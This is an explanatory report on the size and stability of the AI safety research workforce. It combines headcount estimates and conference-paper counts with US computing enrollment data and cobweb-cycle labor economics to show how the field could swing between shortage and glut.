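# Building an AI Safety Research Workforce Through Boom and Bust

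## What is the AI safety research workforce, and what could make it boom and bust?

AI safety research is meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. It includes alignment (making systems pursue what their developers and users intend), evaluation (testing what a system can do and how it behaves), interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model) and governance research (studying the laws, standards and institutions around AI). In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI. By 2025 more than a thousand did, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours.

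A field this small can change size quickly. Public alarm, a large donor or a hiring drive at one company can bring a rush of newcomers within a year. But newcomers need between a few months and six years of preparation, so those who start preparing during a boom may finish after it has ended. People with rare skills may leave during a slump and never come back.

### The work and the ways into it

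Most technical safety research is experimental. Researchers take existing models, look for dangerous abilities or bad behavior, and try out fixes, which involves a lot of programming. A smaller group does theory, proving theorems or reasoning about properties that future systems ought to have. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety technical research* also separates research leads, who propose projects and set direction, from contributors, who carry them out and are often software engineers. Governance researchers spend much of their time explaining technical matters to officials, and need to know how governments actually make policy.

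Some AI safety researchers work on safety teams at AI companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Others work at nonprofits such as METR, which tests new models for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research, which works on preventing harm from models that nobody can fully trust. Universities such as Berkeley, MIT and Cambridge also have safety research groups, as do some government bodies, the best known of which is the UK's AI Security Institute. The jobs cluster in the San Francisco Bay Area and London.

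The slowest way into the field is a doctorate in machine learning, which takes four to six years. The vast majority of research leads have a PhD. Admission is competitive, so an applicant may first need to work as a research assistant for a year or two to get publications and references.

Engineers can move into AI safety much faster. 80,000 Hours has seen exceptional people from other quantitative fields do it in under a year. Google DeepMind's safety team once said, as a rough test for its engineering jobs, that anyone who could reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours was probably worth interviewing.

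Many newcomers now take a fellowship, a selective programme of weeks or months in which they do safety research under a mentor. In late 2025 John Teichman of MATS, a leading fellowship, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They gave the most weight to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had worked with the candidate, ahead of credentials and even publications. A fellowship is a good way to earn such a recommendation. It helps less with jobs that turn safety research into working products, because AI companies mostly fill those with their own engineers, who already know the company's systems.

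### Stock, flow and lag

The stock of a workforce is the number of people working in the field at a given time. Its flows are the numbers of people who enter and leave each year. The training lag is the time between deciding to enter a field and being able to work in it.

Suppose a hypothetical field has 1,000 researchers. Each year 100 leave and 100 newcomers finish a two-year training, so the workforce stays at 1,000. Then the field becomes fashionable, and 300 people start training in each of years 1 and 2. The workforce stays at 1,000 in both years because the people finishing then started before the field became fashionable. It grows to 1,200 in year 3 and 1,400 in year 4. Even if employers lose interest in year 2, the extra 400 people still enter the field unless they drop out.

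Suppose funding then falls and covers only 800 of the 1,400 people. Of the 600 who leave, 250 might find related work, such as computer security, and be able to return to useful safety research within months. The field would then still have 1,050 people available. Durable capacity is whatever ability to do good safety research remains after funding or interest falls, so it includes people like those 250. If all 600 instead take unrelated jobs and their skills go stale, only the 800 remain, and replacing the others takes at least two more years.

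The workforce's capacity depends on experience as well as headcount, since 800 beginners could do much less than 800 people of mixed experience. MATS calls durable capacity the field's priority, by which it means researchers who work with growing autonomy and eventually mentor others.

### How many people there are

The most detailed public headcounts come from one person, Stephen McAleese. In *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022), McAleese estimated that the field had about 300 technical and 100 non-technical full-time equivalents (two half-time workers count as one). Hilton (2023), in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI?*, also estimated a total of about 400. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated about 600 technical and 500 non-technical.

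Both of McAleese's counts started from a list of organizations. The 2025 list had 67 active technical organizations with 604 full-time equivalents, and 49 non-technical ones with 500. For each organization, McAleese looked at the team page, LinkedIn and recent publications, then made "an intuitive guess" at the number of full-time equivalents. The largest technical estimates were 50 for the UK's AI Security Institute, 40 for Anthropic and 31 for METR.

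A list of safety organizations leaves out people who do safety work elsewhere, such as university researchers in ordinary machine-learning groups. Readers pointed out that McAleese's list also lacked many Chinese groups. Its counts for the organizations it did include could be too low. McAleese counted 10 technical researchers at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, while a member of the center counted about 18.

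The non-technical estimate also overcounts in places. McAleese listed 25 people at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of very advanced AI. Of the 489 people in the published non-technical table, 79 work at organizations that McAleese classed as advocacy. The figure of 500 is therefore a poor guide to the number of governance researchers.

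The doubling of technical staff since 2022 is partly growth and partly better counting. In 2022 McAleese estimated that fewer than 50 people had done technical safety research in 2016; by 2025 the estimate for 2016 had risen above 100. One reader inferred from the upward revisions that the current total might also be 50 to 100 percent too low. McAleese attributed the higher estimate to a longer list of organizations and to a new model that assigns each organization its present size in every year since its founding. The model therefore counts 30 safety researchers at Google DeepMind in 2010, which is certainly wrong. Because the model inflates the early counts, the growth rate McAleese fitted to technical staff, 21 percent a year, is probably too low.

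Only rougher figures exist for 2026. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* estimates that "probably around 1,000" people work on alignment and control, while its *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* puts "a few thousand" on the most important challenges from AI, a broader group. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 people who took courses from BlueDot Impact, a training nonprofit, now hold full-time AI safety jobs. If the whole field had 1,100 people, about nine in ten would be BlueDot alumni. That is hard to believe, so either the headcount is too low or BlueDot counts jobs that McAleese would not.

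The effect of the definition is clearest at the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson (2026) estimated how many people OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI employ to make their systems safe. According to the summary in Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, she counted about 373 out of more than 11,000 employees, or 3.4 percent, with roughly 200 of them at OpenAI. McAleese's technical list, which is six months older, has 15 people at OpenAI. Hiring cannot explain most of that gap. Olson's method is not public, and her tally may include content moderation and policy staff whom McAleese would leave out.

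The field has between one thousand and a few thousand people, depending on how broadly one defines it. Its technical core is probably growing by at least 20% a year.

### A second measure: conference papers

Counting papers provides a check that does not depend on where the author works. A count published in 2026 covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three main machine-learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to assign it to one of four categories: AI safety, reliability and truthfulness, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2 percent, as AI safety.

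| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2022 | 48 | 4,998 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Between 2022 and 2025 the number of safety papers rose more than fifteenfold, while McAleese's technical headcount only doubled, apparently because most of the new work comes from people outside the organizations that McAleese lists. The model searched the papers' full texts for links to known safety organizations, training programmes and funders, and found one in 5 of the 9 papers from 2019 but in only 150 of the 954 available from 2026. The search probably missed about a tenth of the links, which is too few to change the conclusion.

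These people could be a reserve for the field, since their salaries do not depend on safety donors. They could also switch to another topic next year without leaving their jobs, and the change would not show up in any headcount.

The paper count is also an imprecise measure of safety research. Interpretability is the largest topic, with 657 papers. Another 298 are on adversarial robustness (keeping a model reliable when someone feeds it inputs designed to fool it), and some of those have little to do with severe harm. Governance has 26 papers. The count excludes workshop papers, preprints and blog posts, where much safety work appears.

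### What could swing the field

Student interest changes the fastest. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic in a post that drew 159 million views. *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) describes how existential risk, long a preoccupation of a small Bay Area circle, became a general topic of conversation within days. The programmes that turn such attention into enrollment can expand with few staff. Kairos, a nonprofit that supports student AI safety groups, had a staff of three in January 2026. It went from 15 campus organizers a semester to over 100, and its mentored research programme, SPAR, grew fivefold to an expected 500 or more participants a round. Across all programmes, about 2,000 research fellows will train in 2026, more than McAleese's total headcount for 2025.

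Funding for AI safety research depends on a few people. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is the largest funder of AI safety work. It is credited in 120 of the conference papers, and the next philanthropic source in 10. MATS writes that it could not run its upcoming programmes without Coefficient Giving and two other donors. Money is plentiful for now. Coefficient Giving's *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) describes dozens of philanthropists hoping to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years. But most of that money is held up because only a handful of advisers can direct it, and one newly hired grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year. When so few people decide, a change in their views or strategy affects the whole field at once.

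A few companies account for much of the hiring, and they reorganize often. In July 2026 OpenAI merged its safety and research groups under a new vice president as its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, left. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) places this in a long line of departures and disbanded teams. Two years earlier, *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported a former researcher's estimate that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people at most tasks) had left. By Olson's figures, OpenAI has more than half of the safety staff at the four companies, so one decision there can change the total. But resignations overstate how many people leave the field, because a person who leaves OpenAI for METR or a university is still in it.

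### Two ways to fail

A field can train more people than it can use, even without a fall in funding. Teichman's interviewees said that each senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before quality suffers, so a rush of fellows can leave too few mentors to go around while donors are still looking for projects. This mainly hurts the newcomers, who have spent months or years preparing for work they do not get. Early signs include rejected applications and short contracts. Economists use the cobweb cycle to model how such gluts follow shortages.

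Losing trained people in a downturn is harder to see, because projects already under way still produce papers for a year or so after the people who began them have started to leave. The loss becomes obvious when demand returns and nobody is available to lead the work. It is also slower to repair, because the most experienced researchers train the rest, and a new research lead usually needs a doctorate and some years of practice.

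A smaller intake lowers the risk of a glut but leaves fewer people who could return after a slump. A larger intake increases that number only if the people who don't find positions in safety research do other work that maintains their skills.

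## How far do enrollments in technical fields swing?

AI safety research is too young to have been through a full boom and bust. Computer science, which many of its researchers studied, has been through two in the United States and may be in a third.

### Two slumps and a long rise

US colleges awarded about 42,000 bachelor's degrees in computer science in 1986, according to the federal National Center for Education Statistics. By the mid-1990s they awarded about 24,500 a year, 42 percent fewer. Then the dot-com boom, the rush of investment into internet companies in the late 1990s, brought students back. Degrees peaked at about 59,500 in 2004 and fell 36 percent, to about 38,000, by 2009.

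The 2004 peak came four years after internet stocks began to crash, because students who had enrolled during the boom were still graduating. The number of new majors fell sooner and more sharply. The Computing Research Association, which surveys university computing departments, counted about 16,000 newly declared computer science majors in 2000 and about 8,000 in 2007.

The number of computer science degrees was slow to recover. Wang, in *Why do so few people major in computer science?*, reports about 54,000 degrees in 2005 and fewer in every later year until 2014, when there were 55,000. Bachelor's degrees in all subjects grew by almost a third over roughly the same period, so computer science's share fell even though its numbers recovered.

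The next boom was much larger. Degrees rose from about 56,000 in 2014 to 122,000 in 2024, according to National Science Foundation figures in The Next Web's *US computer-science enrolment just fell for the first time in 20 years*. Ovide and Van Dam (2026) point out that enrollment returned to around its old level or higher after both earlier slumps (*The hottest college major hit a wall. What happened?*).

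### Record degrees, shrinking intakes

The Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025* has the most detailed data on the current fall in computer science enrollments. Between 2024 and 2025, the number of new students fell by 12.9 percent in bachelor's programs, 10.3 percent in master's programs and 15.0 percent in doctoral programs. Over the same year, the number of bachelor's degrees awarded rose 12.8 percent to a record 32,266, and the number of doctorates rose 16.1 percent.

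Degrees can rise while enrollment falls because a bachelor's degree takes about four years. Most 2025 graduates started around 2021, when enrollment was surging after the pandemic. The drop in new majors in 2025 should reduce the number of graduates in about 2029. Total enrollment includes every year group, so it changes less than the intake does. According to the survey's chapter on *Bachelor's Programs*, new majors fell from 23,712 to 20,664, while total enrollment fell only 4.1 percent, from 127,817 to 122,555. Both were still well above their 2020 levels. Departments expect slightly more graduates in the coming year than they expected a year ago, so degrees could rise again before they fall.

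This lag makes degrees fairly easy to forecast a few years ahead and very hard to forecast after that. In *Assessing and Responding to the Growth of Computer Science Undergraduate Enrollments* (2018), the US National Academies could confidently predict a sharp rise in degrees for the next few years because so many students were already enrolled, but called the picture after that "necessarily less clear", partly because students respond to job prospects.

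Master's programmes are shorter, so they shrink faster. Total master's enrollment in computer science fell by about 26 percent in 2025, to 26,367. The smaller 2025 intake cannot explain most of that drop, because in a two-year programme with equal year groups, a 10 percent cut to one group lowers the total by about 5 percent. The rest must come from smaller intakes in earlier years, students leaving early, or unusually large groups finishing. The Computing Research Association points to graduations from the peak intakes of 2021 and 2022, and to visa and immigration problems.

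The fall in doctoral enrollment matters most for AI safety, which draws most of its research leads from PhD programmes. The students who entered in 2025 will mostly finish between 2029 and 2031. If the usual share of them finish, US universities will produce roughly 15 percent fewer computer science PhDs around then. Larger intakes in 2027 or 2028 would come too late to fill that gap, though researchers who trained abroad could fill some of it. Departments are also losing supervisors. In the departments the association tracks over time, the number of tenure-track assistant professors fell 6.6 percent and the number of full professors fell 5.4 percent.

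The drop in doctoral students is weaker evidence of falling interest than the drop in undergraduates, because a department admits only as many doctoral students as it can fund and supervise. Quinn (2026), in *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year*, reports a National Science Foundation survey in which first-time, full-time graduate enrollment across science, engineering and health fell about 10 percent from 2024 to 2025. Since other sciences are shrinking too, much of computing's fall at graduate level may have little to do with computing.

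### Why the counts disagree

The other main source is the National Student Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that collects enrollment records from colleges that enroll 97 percent of US students. Its figures for the same year differ considerably from Taulbee's.

| Source | Undergraduates counted | Institutions | Change, fall 2024 to fall 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing Research Association | New computer science majors | 83 departments, mostly at research universities | −12.9% |
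| Computing Research Association | All computer science majors | The same 83 | −4.1% |
| Computing Research Association | New majors, apparently in all computing fields | 95 departments | +1.2% |
| Computing Research Association | All majors, apparently in all computing fields | 117 departments | −3.1% |
| National Student Clearinghouse | All declared majors in computer and information science | Almost all four-year colleges | −8.1% |

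The 1.2 percent rise in new majors is surprising next to the 12.9 percent fall in the group of 83, but the two samples differ. The group of 83 contains only departments that reported complete data every year since 2020, while the broader sample includes any department that reported in both 2024 and 2025. The first group had 3,048 fewer new computer science majors, while the broader sample had 476 more new majors overall. If the broader sample includes all of the first group, everything else in it must have gained about 3,500 new majors, or 23 percent. That growth could be partly in computer engineering or information programmes and partly in computer science departments outside the group of 83. The 12.9 percent fall describes a particular set of research universities and should not be treated as a national figure. The evidence for a fall in total enrollment is stronger, because it appears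 in both samples and in the Clearinghouse data.

Total enrollment fell about twice as fast in the Clearinghouse data as in the Taulbee group. The Clearinghouse covers many less selective colleges and a wider range of subjects, including information technology. Research universities may have lost a smaller share of their students because they had more applicants to spare.

Computing enrollment has continued to fall. In spring 2026 it was 8.4 percent lower than a year earlier at four-year colleges and 11.2 percent lower at two-year colleges, according to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Final Spring Enrollment Trends* (2026). The center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) reports that in fall 2026 computing enrollment fell 12.4 percent at four-year colleges, 12.3 percent at two-year colleges and 10.4 percent among graduate students, while undergraduate enrollment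 in all subjects rose 0.6 percent.

Those fall figures may change, because only about 46 percent of institutions had submitted data and the final numbers come out in January (Palmer and Knott, 2026, *Preliminary Enrollment Data Shows Slower Growth*). A year earlier, Higher Ed Dive reported preliminary declines of between 5.8 and 15 percent in different parts of higher education. The final range was 3.6 to 14.0 percent (National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, 2026, *Final Fall Enrollment Trends*). A similar revision this year would still leave a large decline. If the 12.4 percent figure holds, the number of computing majors at four-year colleges will have dropped from about 660,000 in fall 2024 to about 530,000 in fall 2026, a loss of almost a fifth in two years.

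Jacob Light, an economist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, counts course enrollments instead of majors, using data on more than 50 million course sections at 1,019 US colleges since 1996. According to The Next Web, computer science course enrollments at the average college fell about 4.6 percent in 2025–26 from a year earlier, and the subject's share of all enrollments fell for the first time in about two decades. Enrollments probably fell less than majors did because non-majors are taking more of the places. ABC News' *AI boom means everyone wants to dabble in computer science* (2026) describes psychology and music students taking AI courses, and a department at Northwestern that is busier than ever despite fewer incoming majors.

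### Jobs, AI tools and visas

Light lists five possible causes: a weaker market for junior developers, doubts about the value of the degree, weaker preparation in mathematics, demographic shifts linked to immigration, and the rise of data science. The course data cannot show which of them are responsible, but other evidence makes some more plausible than others.

Weaker entry-level hiring probably explains a good deal of the decline. Ovide and Van Dam write that graduates are plentiful but companies such as Google and Meta no longer hire as many of them, partly because those companies overhired during the pandemic. Changes in pay fit this explanation. In *Computer science has hit its high water mark*, the workforce data firm Revelio Labs compared majors between 2020 and 2024 and found that those whose graduates' salary premium fell tended to lose students. Software-related majors accounted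 for most of the decline within science and engineering. This is only a correlation, but it covers years when AI tools could do much less programming than they can now.

A crowded field can put students off before they look at salaries. One student told Ovide and Van Dam that he chose mechanical engineering largely because so many strong classmates were applying for computer science.

The effect of AI coding tools is hard to separate from that of hiring, since one reason companies hire fewer junior programmers is that AI agents now do much of their work. Ovide and Van Dam report that economists still dispute how much AI has added to unemployment among young programmers. Companies eventually recover from overhiring, as they did after the dot-com crash, but if AI has permanently replaced much of entry-level programming, the two earlier recoveries are a poor guide to what happens next.

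Visas explain little of the decline in undergraduate computing enrollment. According to the National Student Clearinghouse Research Center, international undergraduate enrollment across all subjects rose 3.2 percent in fall 2025, while undergraduate computing enrollment shrank. Visas matter much more for graduate programmes, some of which take over half of their new master's students from abroad. International graduate enrollment across all subjects fell 5.9 percent in the same term, and graduate enrollment in computing fell 14.0 percent. New limits on federal loans to graduate students may have added to the decline in 2026.

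Some students are also leaving college altogether. The National Student Clearinghouse's *Computer Science Enrollment Is Cooling* (2026) reports that 85.0 percent of students who started a computer science bachelor's degree in fall 2024 were still in college a year later. That was the lowest rate among the ten largest majors. Engineering had the highest, at 93.1 percent.

### How much of the fall is relabelling

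Colleges have created many new degrees close to computer science, so some of the students missing from computing majors may be studying much the same things under another name. Ovide and Van Dam compare the loss of roughly 54,000 computing majors in fall 2025 with the more than 35,000 students in data science and data analytics, up from a few hundred in 2020. The National Student Clearinghouse's *The Changing Landscape of Postsecondary Education* (2026) gives a higher figure for the two data majors, nearly 80,000, apparently because it includes graduate students.

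The comparison makes relabelling look larger than it is, because the loss of 54,000 students happened in one year, while data majors took five years to gain 35,000. The average gain was about 7,000 a year, or 13 percent of the loss. Even if half the five-year gain had come in the last year, and all those students would otherwise have chosen computer science, data majors would explain only about a third of the fall.

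New AI degrees explain little of the fall in computer and information science enrollment. The federal classification of subjects puts AI inside that field, so a student who moves from a computer science degree to an AI degree normally stays in the total. The National Student Clearinghouse found that nearly every major group within the field lost students in spring 2026.

High school exam data provide a check on college enrollment figures, because the names of college degrees cannot affect them. The number of students taking the Advanced Placement exam in programming, which can earn them college credit, rose from 15,660 in 2002 to 98,136 in 2024. It has fallen in both years since, according to the newsletter Tech Unpacked, while the numbers taking the biology, chemistry and introductory physics exams each grew by more than 10 percent.

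Engineering has probably taken more students from computer science than data science has. Engineering majors rose 7.3 percent in fall 2025, with electrical engineering up 14 percent and mechanical engineering up 11 percent. National totals cannot show how many of these students would otherwise have studied computing. Those who did switch are learning a different subject, not computing under another name. Some could still enter AI safety, since people from other quantitative subjects can move into the field.

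### Petroleum engineering

Students' response to pay is easier to see in petroleum engineering than in computer science, because petroleum engineers mostly depend on one industry while computer science graduates can work in almost any. Kuehn and Salzman (2018), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, compared median salaries across engineering occupations between 2005 and 2014. Most barely grew, but petroleum engineering stood out for its high pay and sharp increases.

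Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn studied the supply of petroleum engineers in another chapter of the same book. Degrees fell after the oil price collapsed in the mid-1980s, stayed low through the 1990s, and climbed again once oil prices and salaries rose in the 2000s. Pay in most other branches of engineering was nearly flat, so general enthusiasm for engineering probably doesn't explain the later rise. The lag between enrolling and graduating could hurt students. Someone who started in fall 2013, when oil was above $100 a barrel, graduated in 2017, when it was around $50.

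Like petroleum engineering, AI safety depends on a few sources of money. But its researchers, like computer scientists, have skills that other employers want, so a fall in funding would not necessarily leave them without work.

Swings in degrees also don't translate directly into swings in the workforce. In 2013 only 38 percent of people with an engineering bachelor's degree worked as engineers, according to Kuehn and Salzman. Between a fifth and a quarter of working engineers had college degrees in other subjects, and nearly 12 percent had no degree at all. When employers need more engineers, they can hire people who trained years earlier or in another field.

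### From national data to a field of a thousand

One percent of 2024's computer science graduates would outnumber the roughly 1,100 people McAleese counted in AI safety in 2025. Even if the number of graduates fell by 42 percent, as it did after 1986, about 70,000 would still graduate each year, far more than AI safety could employ. National enrollment is therefore a poor predictor of how many people will enter the field, which depends on how many graduates choose it and how many places it has for them. AI safety training programmes have been growing fast while computer science enrollment shrinks.

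The supply of PhDs is a tighter limit. In the Computing Research Association's broader sample, the 98 departments that reported doctorates for both years awarded 2,048 PhDs in 2025, across all computing topics. Hiring 100 new PhDs a year from those departments for AI safety would take about one in twenty of their graduates, and AI companies and universities would be competing for the same people. A 15 percent fall in new PhDs would make this hiring noticeably harder.

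National figures are a poor guide to how much a small field can swing. Enrollment in four-year computing majors in the US fell 8.1 percent in fall 2025, the largest one-year drop in student numbers for any major discipline since at least 2020. The UK's AI Security Institute alone employs about 8 percent of the people on McAleese's technical list. If it closed and its staff left the field, the technical workforce would shrink by about the same percentage.

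The number of new computer science majors fell 12.9 percent in the same year that degrees reached a record, so anyone watching only graduates would have thought the boom was still under way. Headcounts and published papers have the same weakness in AI safety, because they reflect decisions that people made earlier. Applications and new starts would show a downturn sooner, but there seems to be no yearly public count of them for the whole field.

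## Why does a shortage of researchers turn into a glut?

When a field runs short of people, employers raise pay and more students choose it. Those students finish years later, having signed up without knowing how many others would finish with them. If too many arrive, pay falls, fewer students choose the field, and it runs short again. This is called the cobweb cycle, after the shape it makes on a graph of supply and demand, as 80,000 Hours' *Why are wages less stable in skilled professions?* (2015) explains.

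When supply responds with a delay, a market settles down only under certain conditions, which *How Macroeconomists Lost Control of Stabilization Policy* (2020) sets out. Mordecai Ezekiel's cobweb theory of 1938 gave this reason to doubt Adam Smith, who thought that if sellers brought too much of something to market, its price would drop and supply would soon match demand again.

### Deriving the cycle

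Two equations are enough to produce the cycle. In the first, pay depends on how many people are working now:

w(t) = a − bN(t)

Here w is pay, N is the number of workers, and t counts training periods. A larger a means stronger demand, and b is how much pay falls when one more worker arrives.

In the other equation, the number of workers depends on what the job paid one training period earlier, when they chose it:

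N(t) = c + d × w(t−1)

Here, c is the number of people who would do the work whatever it paid, and d is how many more people each extra unit of pay attracts. The equation assumes myopic expectations, meaning people act as if today's pay will still hold when their training ends.

There is one level of pay, w*, and one size of workforce, N*, at which nothing changes from one period to the next. Subtracting these values from the two equations leaves the gaps:

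N(t) − N* = d × [w(t−1) − w*]

w(t) − w* = −b × [N(t) − N*]

Putting the first of these into the second gives:

w(t) − w* = −bd × [w(t−1) − w*]

So each gap is −bd times the one before it. Because of the minus sign, high pay leads to low pay and a shortage leads to a glut. The swings shrink if bd is below 1, continue forever at the same size if it is exactly 1, and grow until something outside the model stops them if it is above 1. Near equilibrium, bd equals the elasticity of supply (the percentage change in the number of workers when pay rises by one percent) divided by the elasticity of demand. The swings therefore shrink only when employers respond to pay more strongly than workers do.

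A hypothetical field has labor supply N = 200 + 8w and demand w = 200 − 0.1N, where N is the number of workers and w is their pay in thousands of dollars. It starts in equilibrium, with 1,000 workers earning $100,000 each. Demand then jumps to w = 236 − 0.1N. The new equilibrium is 1,160 workers earning $120,000 each, but the field takes a long time to reach it.

| Training periods since the jump | Pay | Workforce | Workforce compared with 1,160 |
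| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the jump | 100 | 1,000 | |
| 0 | 136 | 1,000 | −160 |
| 1 | 107.2 | 1,288 | +128 |
| 2 | 130.2 | 1,058 | −102 |
| 3 | 111.8 | 1,242 | +82 |
| 4 | 126.6 | 1,094 | −66 |

Here bd is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8, so each gap is four-fifths the size of the last. Pay of 136 attracts 288 extra people, although the field needs only 160 more in the long run. If training takes four years, the field is still 66 people short 16 years after the jump.

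A shortage doesn't have to lead to a glut if demand keeps growing, as Syverson (1988) points out in *Engineering Undergraduate Enrollment and the Engineering Labor Market*. In the example, pay would stay at 136 if employers wanted another 288 people by the time the newcomers finished training. Fast growth can therefore hide an intake that would be far too large if demand were steady.

### When people can switch in within months

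The example assumes that every new worker needs a full training period. Now suppose that half of the response to pay comes from experienced people in related jobs, who can move within months:

N(t) = 200 + 4w(t−1) + 4w(t)

The long-run equilibrium is the same, 1,160 workers earning 120. But when demand jumps, about 100 people switch into the field almost immediately, so pay rises only to 125.7 instead of 136. That attracts fewer trainees. One training period later the workforce is 1,176, which is 16 too many instead of 128, and pay is 118.4. After another period the workforce is 1,155, and the cycle is practically over.

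Each gap is now about 29 percent of the one before it, down from 80 percent. If d₁ is the delayed response to pay and d₂ the quick one, the ratio between successive gaps is −bd₁/(1 + bd₂). Quick entry shrinks the gaps by replacing some of the delayed response and by weakening the pay signal that causes the rest. The same formula applies when demand falls, because people who can switch in quickly can also switch out quickly. When they leave, pay falls less for the people who remain.

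Syverson lists several quick sources of engineers: recent engineering graduates who would otherwise take other jobs, people who put off retirement, scientists from other fields, technicians who move up, and immigrants. Employers still hired mostly new graduates, partly because they doubted the quality of the alternatives. The National Academies' *Neglected Margins of Adjustment*, a workshop report on markets for doctoral scientists, warns that employers facing a shortage may accept less able people. Breakthroughs may then become rarer, and managers may have to supervise more closely.

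Immigration can be one of the fastest sources of new workers. The National Academy of Engineering's *Cobweb Model of the Engineering Labor Market* (2018) notes that the US expanded temporary visas for skilled workers in 1990, which let employers adjust the number of engineers they employed within about a year instead of four. The academy concludes that this quicker adjustment makes the cycles of shortage and glut faster and the changes in pay smaller.

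Bound, Braga and colleagues (2012), in *Recruitment of Foreigners in the Market for Computer Scientists*, estimated how foreign hiring affected that market during the internet boom. In their model, firms could hire new graduates, technical workers from other occupations, or foreigners. If firms had been unable to hire more foreigners than in 1994, computer scientists in 2004 would have earned 2.8 to 3.8 percent more, and 7.0 to 13.6 percent more Americans would have worked in the occupation. Total employment in the occupation would have been 3.8 to 9.0 percent lower. These estimates come from simulations, so they depend on how well the model describes the market. They fit the cobweb logic, since foreign hiring in the simulations limited the rise in pay, and fewer Americans entered the field as a result.

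A field that relies on immigration avoids the delay of training researchers, but it depends on visa policy, which can change faster than any university can expand.

### Were engineering students short-sighted?

Economists have argued about the cobweb more in engineering than in any other field. An engineering degree takes four or five years, and firms cannot easily replace an engineer's skills. Kuehn and Salzman write that these conditions can drive pay up considerably in the short run and produce cycles that most labor markets don't have.

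In *A Cobweb Model of the Supply and Starting Salary of New Engineers*, Freeman (1976) studied the US market for new engineers from 1948 to 1972. As Syverson describes the model, starting salaries fall when many engineers have just graduated, and rise with spending on research and development and with the output of durable goods such as machinery. Enrollment rises with engineers' starting salaries, falls when other professions pay more, and depends partly on the previous year's enrollment. These relationships produce a cobweb cycle in which a large graduating class lowers starting pay, so fewer freshmen choose engineering and the class that graduates four years later is small.

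Syverson extended the analysis to 1986 and found that the model still tracked enrollment. R&D spending and relative starting pay mattered, while population trends did not. In the early 1970s the number of 18-year-olds was growing but engineering enrollment fell, and in the early 1980s enrollment rose even though the number of 18-year-olds was shrinking.

The pattern does not appear in every profession. B. Peter Pashigian's 1977 study of lawyers, which Syverson reviews, found that supply adjusted too slowly to produce cobweb swings.

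Ryoo and Rosen (2004), in *The Engineering Labor Market*, questioned whether engineering students were really so short-sighted. Their model has four equations, which QuantEcon's *Rosen Schooling Model*, an online economics lecture, writes out in simplified form:

- Pay falls as the number of engineers rises, and moves with demand: w(t) = −αN(t) + demand.
- If training takes k years, the workforce k years from now is whoever remains from the year before, plus today's new students: N(t+k) = δN(t+k−1) + n(t), where δ is the share who stay each year.
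- The value of entering, v(t), is the pay a student expects in every year from graduation onward, with later years counting for less.
- The number of new students rises with that value: n(t) = s × v(t) + other influences on supply.

The model differs from the simple cobweb in two ways. First, most engineers stay from year to year, so only newcomers make a fresh choice. Second, students care about pay after graduation, so they have to guess how many others will be competing with them. A freshman who sees crowded engineering schools expects lower pay later and is less likely to enroll. This resembles the reasoning of the student who told Ovide and Van Dam that he avoided computer science because so many strong classmates were applying.

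Ryoo and Rosen combined a national household survey with counts of engineering students and federal data on research spending, covering about 40 years. They measured engineering graduates as a share of all college graduates, and R&D spending as a share of the economy, so that general growth would not distort the results. They then tested models in which students considered current pay, past pay, future pay, or a mixture of past and future pay. Enrollment was very sensitive to career prospects, and a model with some forward-looking students fitted the data reasonably well. This model implies smaller swings than Freeman's.

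Rational expectations are forecasts that use the available information, including how many others are already in training. They can sometimes be wrong, but they have no consistent error. In QuantEcon's simulations, a temporary rise in demand attracts fewer students with rational expectations when training takes seven or ten years than when it takes four, because more of the boom will be over when they graduate. Myopic students would enroll in the same numbers however long the training took.

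The evidence only partly separates the two theories. Syverson observes that Freeman's equation for new engineering students and Pashigian's for new law students are very similar, even though Pashigian assumed rational expectations. In both, enrollment depends on demand, pay elsewhere and the number of people already qualified. When booms last for several years, current pay helps predict future pay, so a student who responds to it may be forecasting sensibly. Ryoo and Rosen's account is more convincing for engineers because it uses a longer record, but it doesn't rule out that some students are myopic.

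### Why one good year can cause a long dip

Even students who forecast well can produce a rise followed by a slump. *Enrollment Responses to Labour Market Conditions* (Majumdar and Shimotsu, 2006) applied Ryoo and Rosen's approach to Canadian scientists and engineers and used the estimates to simulate two increases in R&D spending.

The market adjusted fairly smoothly to a permanent increase. It came within 80 percent of its new level in about two to eight years, plus the four years needed for training. After a one-time increase, the number of science graduates rose at first, then fell below its normal level and stayed there for a long time.

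The dip happens because the extra graduates are still working after the extra money has gone. Suppose a field has 1,000 people, and each year 5 percent leave and 50 newcomers replace them. A burst of funding then adds 200 more. If people keep leaving at the same rate, about 120 of those 200 remain ten years later. They hold down pay and fill jobs that newcomers would have taken, so a well-informed student has good reason to choose another field until enough of them leave.

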